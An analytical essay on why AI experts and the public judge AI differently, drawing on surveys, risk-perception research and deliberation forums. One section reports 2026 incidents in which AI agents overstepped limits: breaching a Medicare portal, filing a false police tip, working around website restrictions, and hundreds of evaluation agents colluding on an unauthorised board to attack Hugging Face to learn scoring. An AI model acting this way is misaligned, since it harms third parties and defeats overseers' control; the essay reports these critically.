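| **Who bears it** | People subject to automated decisions, workers, people near data centres | Mainly people whom institutions fail to protect | Everybody | Owners of attacked systems at first, then everybody |
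| **When** | Now | Over decades | Once AI surpasses human control, perhaps within years | Serious attacks possible in 2027, with worse to follow |
| **Evidence that would count** | Records of errors, appeals and resource use | Adoption rates, tests on open-ended work | Scientific agreement that control is possible | Tests for dangerous abilities, incident reports |
| **Remedy** | Human accountability, restrictions on use | Resilience and better institutions | A ban or strict limits until AI is safe | Mandatory tests, waiting periods, a slower pace |

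Outside scrutiny has a lot of support. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside the companies, as supervisors sometimes do inside banks. Kapoor and colleagues run their own tests, and *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's claim to show why independent evaluation matters. Salvaggio thinks nobody should trust an agent's code until someone has verified it. Khlaaf's employer, the AI Now Institute, complains that companies rely on narrow and self-serving benchmarks.

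But they would have inspectors look for different things. Amodei's tests cover national security and loss of control. A benefits program that wrongly rejected pensioners would pass all of them, and an evaluator in Anthropic's offices might never hear about the mistake because it would happen at a government agency. Catching it would require records of the agency's decisions and a working appeals system.

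Amodei and the campaigners also place the burden of proof differently. If tests couldn't show whether a powerful new model was safe, the Future of Life Institute's ban would make developers of superintelligence wait until scientists agreed that it was. Amodei's scheme would let the government block a model that presented an unacceptable risk, but an inconclusive result might not be enough. Inconclusive results are likely to be common because methods for testing AI are still imperfect.

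### What the incidents of 2026 can test

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

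In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little damage. But Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some on American government sites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

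The largest incident also happened in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation would be scored.

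The Hugging Face break-in was a main reason Amodei called for a slower pace. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His argument depends on the faults persisting as the agents become more capable. Developers now know about these faults and can train against them, though similar incidents at several companies suggest that the faults are hard to remove.

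The forecast is also hard to check, because if no such attack has happened by September 2027, Amodei can say that agents had the ability but safeguards stopped them. Evaluators would have to test the ability directly, on computers not connected to the internet.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra interpret the same break-in differently. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question an instruction once following it had become absurd. On their account, the agents at Hugging Face showed the limits of AI's intelligence because they carried on with a plan they couldn't question. This may be a good description of what went wrong, but it isn't very reassuring, since a powerful agent that can't recognise an absurd plan is close to what people who fear rogue AI have in mind. Archer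 and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks.

The incidents fit Salvaggio's warning about accountability particularly well. The Philadelphia police and the Australian government were not customers and had agreed to nothing, yet they had to deal with the results months later. His warnings about slopware and wasted computing concern everyday use of agents, and the incidents provide little evidence about that.

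Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that the damage was small and that ordinary defences, such as a police spam filter, helped limit it. Governments also responded through familiar institutions. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). But hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had requested, and some found a way around a restriction, which ordinary tools don't do. This behaviour fits poorly with the view that AI is a tool people can control without drastic measures.

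Campaigners who want a halt have the clearest support for their claim that leading developers have failed to keep control of agents they already have. The incidents don't show that a future system would escape control permanently or kill anyone, and all of these agents were eventually detected. The incidents also don't show how often agents misbehave. Fortune counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents OpenAI ran, how closely it watched them and how many cases it missed.

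## Which explanations of the gap hold up, and what changes people's minds?

Developers, campaigners and critics drew different lessons from the same incidents in 2026, just as technologists and the public do from the same improvements in AI. Surveys can at least partly test the predictions of each of the six common explanations for the gap between technologists and the public.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
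|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | People who know more about AI judge it more as experts do | Weakly. They fear AI slightly less, but are often less keen to use it |
| Different experience | Heavy users share technologists' views | Fits expectations about ability better than it fits approval |
| Different values | The groups expect the same results but disagree about whether they are good | Fits some subjects, such as job losses, but not most of the overall gap |
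| Financial or career interest | Company experts are more positive than university experts | Fits trust in companies, but explains little of the rest |
| Distrust of those in charge | People who distrust AI companies expect worse results | Fits support for regulation. Many distrustful experts are still optimistic |
| Self-selection | People are already positive about AI when they enter the field | Plausible, but the evidence is indirect |

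Several of these explanations can apply to the same person. A researcher may have chosen the field because she liked AI, learned more about it there, and may now own shares in a company that sells it.

### Does knowledge make people more positive?

If the gap existed only because the public knew too little about AI, people who understand AI better should be keener on it. In each of the four groups polled for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), between 64% and 74% of people predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

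Their seven studies mostly found the opposite. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question quiz about AI and said how much of a writing assignment they would leave to a chatbot, on a five-step scale from none of it to all of it. Students who got ten more questions right chose a level about half a step lower on average. In another study, people who scored lower on a quiz reported using AI more often over the previous six months.

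Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. If a program predicts which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may feel awe because the task seems to need a sense of humour, while someone who knows more sees pattern matching. The researchers found that the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, with people who knew more about AI being keener on it.

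But being willing to use AI is different from approving of its effects. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower quiz scores were more afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought AI less capable. Both links were in the direction the knowledge explanation predicts, but they were very weak. The published statistics imply that quiz scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in fear and 2% in perceived capability.

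Careless answers could also produce some of these results. Someone who clicks at random gets a low quiz score and gives middling answers to everything else. If most people prefer a human to judge a joke and a computer to do a calculation, this respondent looks unusually keen on AI for the joke and unusually reluctant to use it for the calculation. That would create the reversal even if nobody felt awe. In the student study, 42% failed an attention check, but the result held when Tully and colleagues excluded them, so carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation.

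Many surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge instead of testing it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) describes a Swedish survey in which people who rated their knowledge of AI higher were less likely to be in the group most sceptical about AI-driven change. This may be because they did know more, or because confident people rate themselves higher and also make bolder predictions.

A Harvard study shows how unreliable such ratings can be. Researchers asked roughly 5,400 American adults whether they knew of various AI executives, including Susan Milner and Craig Dalton, who don't exist. *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 53% of men and 40% of women claimed to know of the invented executives. Some were probably bluffing, but others may have thought they had heard such ordinary names before.

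IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that men and women differed much less in factual knowledge than in confidence. Harvard's own summary, the Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), reports a similar mismatch in use. Women were more likely than men to say in the survey that they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no significant difference.

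The men were also more optimistic about AI, which led Landymore to joke that ignorance is bliss. The reported figures don't show that the optimists were the same people who said they recognised the invented executives. But a survey that relies on self-rated knowledge may partly measure confidence.

### What experts don't know

Technologists have gaps in their knowledge too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics, about ideas from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because those help with almost any goal.

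Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field's summary says that just 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A third were equally unfamiliar with the more basic problem of alignment.

The experts who knew less about these ideas tended to worry less. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

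His evidence for that is thin. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% is roughly four people. The sample included about ten safety researchers, almost all of whom rejected the idea that AI can always be turned off. If all ten were familiar with the term and none agreed with the idea, then about 27% of the other experts familiar with the term agreed, which is much closer to 41%. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts thought people overstate catastrophic risks.

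Worry could also lead people to read about safety, and an engineer who finds the subject unconvincing has little reason to learn its vocabulary. And people can know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the experts agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

Experts may also misjudge the public. Pew's Eileen Yam told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that nearly 80% of AI experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of Americans said they did. The experts may be partly right, since people don't always notice the AI inside a map or a shopping website. But a developer who thinks nearly everyone already uses AI several times a day will probably misunderstand why so many people feel it is being introduced without their agreement.

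The public doesn't generally dismiss AI as hype, either. Yam said that 21% of Americans thought people made too much of AI and 36% thought people made too little of it.

### Dread and control

Psychologists studied a similar disagreement long before language models existed. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic reviewed research in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power first, while specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th. But the specialists ranked X-rays as riskier than the League's members did, placing them 7th rather than 22nd.

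The specialists' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year. The public's rankings depended more on dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was strongest for dangers that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, or unfairly distributed. Unfamiliarity was greatest for new dangers whose effects were invisible or might take years to appear.

People meant more by "risk" than the number of deaths, so Slovic didn't conclude that the public was irrational. When researchers asked people to estimate annual deaths, their answers were roughly similar to the technical estimates. A person can know that cars kill far more people than nuclear power stations and still care that drivers choose to drive, while neighbours of a power station may have had no choice.

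Dread fits public opinion of AI fairly well, especially in people's sense of control. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans thought they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. Yam contrasted this with the early internet, which people chose to use. In a 1999 poll, 62% said they liked having access to so much information. She also noticed that many people mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in their answers about AI, whereas nobody had grown up watching films that portrayed smartphones as a threat.

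Unfamiliarity fits less well, because young adults use chatbots more than other Americans but are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

Slovic's account of experts doesn't apply well to AI. The experts he studied assessed risks for a living and had accident statistics to work from. AI has no agreed death count, and the experts in most AI surveys build or study the technology but don't necessarily assess its dangers. They also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. Field cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts it near zero. So researchers can't take the experts' average estimate as the true risk and treat any difference between it and the public's estimate as public error.

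Another of Slovic's ideas, that an accident can matter as a signal beyond the damage it does, is more useful here. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but it changed the nuclear industry's future because people took it as evidence that those in charge didn't understand the technology. The Hugging Face break-in also did little damage, but someone who became much more worried after it might have sensibly reasoned that developers had lost track of 1,200 agents they thought they had isolated.

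### Judging the people in charge

The sociologist Brian Wynne objected that research on risk perception often misses what the public is judging. People usually encounter a technology through companies, regulators and scientists who make promises about it, and they don't need to know the science to judge whether those promises were kept.

His best-known example comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The government restricted sheep sales, and its scientists expected the problem to last about three weeks, but on some farms the restrictions lasted for decades. The scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which hold caesium so tightly that plants take up little of it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, caesium kept passing into the grass and then into the sheep.

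The farmers also knew things that the scientists ignored. In one trial, scientists fenced in sheep to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep would do badly when penned, and the scientists later abandoned the trial. Farmers could conclude that the scientists were too sure of themselves without understanding caesium chemistry.

Several findings about AI fit Wynne's account. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, people trusted AI companies less than any other institution listed. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports that Americans were most concerned about something other people might do with AI, which was to manipulate an election with realistic fake photos and recordings. Nearly 60% were very or extremely concerned about this, compared with less than 30% for robots caring for the elderly.

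Distrust also seems to affect which policies people want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found, in a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, that support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems was higher among people who saw more risk and lower among those who trusted AI companies.

But distrust of companies can't explain most of the gap between experts and the public, because experts distrust them nearly as much. University experts in Pew's survey were as doubtful about companies as the public, yet far more likely to expect AI to be good for the country. Experts and the public differ much more over the technology itself. In Yam's figures, 51% of experts and 13% of the public would trust AI with important decisions.

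Wynne's account might still explain part of the gap if distrust matters more to people with less power. A professor who distrusts AI companies can usually decide how to use their products in her own research, while a call-centre worker with the same opinion has to accept whatever system his employer buys. Pew's published results don't test this, but a survey could by asking workers whether they had any say over the AI in their workplace.

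### Values

Political values are an unreliable guide to opinions about AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper, linked conservative views with opposition to AI that takes on important tasks. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans in both Pew's and YouGov's polls. People's political values probably didn't reverse in five years, so the change may have more to do with what AI does now, or with which politicians and businesspeople people associate with it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found only small differences between the parties' views in California of AI's effects on work, the economy and government.

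Values matter more when people decide where AI belongs. Wiblin and Yam discussed Pew results in which 73% of Americans wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 66% wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. But 70% were happy for it to help search for financial crimes. Someone who thinks religious advice should come from a person might still object to AI giving it, even if the model were more accurate.

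Such differences probably have a limited effect on the overall gap, since Brauner and colleagues traced most of it to how much risk and benefit people expected. The clearest exception in their German study was job loss, which only the public rated as clearly bad.

### Interest and self-selection

People who work at AI companies have the most obvious financial reason to like AI. If that reason explained most of the gap, university experts' views should be much closer to the public's. The table uses Pew's 2024 figures.

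| Answer | Company experts | University experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States | 63% | 55% | 17% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 80% | 75% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned | 54% | 45% | 11% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | 59% |

On AI's effect on the country, company experts were 46 points more positive than the public, and university experts were 38 points more positive. Working for a company is therefore associated with a difference of only 8 points, about the size of the margin of error. Self-interest seems to matter most on the last question, where people at companies judge companies.

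This is only a rough test, because university researchers have interests too. They may want grants or industry jobs, or want their subject to be important. Students made up 40% of Pew's experts, and many of them could have been hoping for jobs at the companies they were judging.

A person's position at work can also make them trust AI, even when they have no special knowledge of it. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) describes a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, in which a third of managers and executives trusted it over their own judgment, compared with 16% of other employees. Executives may gain more from cheaper work and have less to lose from automation. But managers also do different tasks, such as summarising reports, and AI may be more trustworthy on those tasks.

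Self-selection would explain why experts at universities and companies are both so positive. People who like AI are more likely to spend years studying it than people who find it dull or alarming. In Pew's survey, 57% of experts under 30 thought AI would be good for the country, compared with 54% of experts aged 45 and over and 21% of all adults under 30. If working on AI gradually made people optimistic, the older experts should have been more positive than the younger ones.

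We would expect that if people were already optimistic when they entered the field. But they could also become optimistic during their first year of training, and today's older experts entered a very different field. Researchers could settle this by surveying students before they choose a subject and following them into their careers.

### Men and women in the profession

Men and women differ in their views of AI even among experts. Of the experts Pew surveyed, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned about AI. Male experts were also 27 points more positive than female experts about whether AI would be good for the country, while the difference between men and women in the general public was 10 points.

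The gap between men and women looks much larger among professionals, but few people in the general public were positive at all. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to give a positive answer, so professional knowledge seems to change the relative gap very little.

In other surveys, women outside the profession are also more wary of AI than men. The Carnegie Endowment found that 36% of Californian men and 18% of Californian women expected AI to improve the state's economy. Northeastern Global News (2026) describes a study of about 3,000 Americans and Canadians in which women saw AI as riskier than men did, especially when its economic effects were uncertain.

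Differences in how institutions treat people may also contribute to the gap. In Pew's survey, 27% of female experts thought that AI's designers took women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of male experts. The female experts belong to the profession, so their doubts are hard to attribute to ignorance of it. Their view fits Wynne's argument that people judge institutions by how those institutions treat them.

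### The safety researchers

In Field's survey, other groups were further apart than universities and industry. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
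| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance, since only about 18 people were from industry. The safety researchers differed from both groups on every statement. They expected more from existing methods and were much more worried.

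Self-selection probably explains a lot of this split, because people who fear a catastrophe have a strong reason to work on preventing it. Their jobs also depend on others taking the danger seriously. Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship programme, so they may be unusually alike. Only about 10% of the people he invited took part.

### Do warnings change what people worry about?

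Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* discusses this argument and quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

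These experiments are good evidence that one worry doesn't automatically push out another in a person's mind. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But the distraction argument is often about institutions. If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings, each day it spends on extinction is one it can't spend on benefit fraud software, even if every member cares about both. The AI Now Institute complains that governments neglect present harms, and experiments on individual readers don't test that claim.

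Raising concern is also easier than persuading people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily relate such a distant idea to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for campaign and policy organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they have good reason to find out which messages work, but they may also be inclined to conclude that a new approach is needed.

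The two studies are compatible, because a headline about extinction can make someone more worried for a few minutes without changing how they vote. This fits The Argument's poll, in which most voters who thought extinction was likely did not name AI as a top issue.

Online experiments usually measure opinions soon after people read the message, so they can't show how long an effect lasts. In daily life, people also see competing messages, such as a warning about extinction and news of a new cancer treatment. A better test would be to survey the same people again a month later and ask whether they had done anything, such as writing to a politician.

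A demonstration might have a stronger effect than a headline. Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents in a few months because he kept trying them on his own work. But a demonstration mainly gives people evidence of what a model can do, which can make them more worried as well as more impressed.

### What happens when people have time to discuss AI?

Public deliberation gives people much more time to think than an experiment with headlines does. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab polls a broad sample of people, has them read briefing papers, discuss them in small groups and question experts, and then polls them again.

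In October 2023 the lab and Meta held a forum on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country thought AI had had a positive effect. Most participants accepted chatbots that use past conversations or behave like humans, provided that users know about it. A poll asking only whether people like AI would not have measured that condition. But the chatbots of 2023 were far less capable than today's agents. The lab has since worked with several technology companies on a forum about agents.

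Factors other than the discussion can change participants' views between the two polls. Suppose support for letting agents make purchases rises from 40% to 55% among participants, and from 40% to 45% in a similar group that didn't attend. The forum then accounts for about 10 of the 15 points, and news or other events probably account for the rest.

If a company helps set a forum's questions, higher approval at the end may also partly reflect which objections people had a chance to discuss. For example, a company can learn from a forum whether an agent should ask before spending money, but participants who would rather the company didn't build the agent at all can say so only if the organisers put that on the agenda.

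### Do technologists change their minds too?

Field tried to change experts' views with short readings. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts: a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Experts became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

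If experts were sceptical mainly because they lacked knowledge, a good summary should probably have had more effect. But only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large change. Reading one short passage is also a weak test for people who have spent years forming their views.

None of these texts came from people who had lost work to AI or had to challenge an automated decision. Wiblin, a self-described insider, gives one example of how hearing from the public can affect insiders. He uses AI for hours every day and says he has never felt more mentally active, so the public's fear that AI will weaken human abilities didn't match his experience.

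A schoolteacher's answer in one of Pew's surveys changed how Wiblin saw the issue. She wrote that children need to develop curiosity and problem-solving with their own brains, and that adults who remember a world without AI should help them do it. Wiblin then imagined his own child growing up with an AI that could always do the task better. He still disagreed with the public on other subjects, and thought the 36% of Americans who wanted no AI in mental health support were making a big mistake.

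One podcast host's reaction is weak evidence about engineers at AI companies. Researchers could test engineers the way they test the public, by polling a group, arranging for half of them to spend a day with people whose work or benefits depend on automated systems, and polling everyone again some months later. They should also check what the engineers do afterwards, because an engineer could become more sympathetic and still build the same product.
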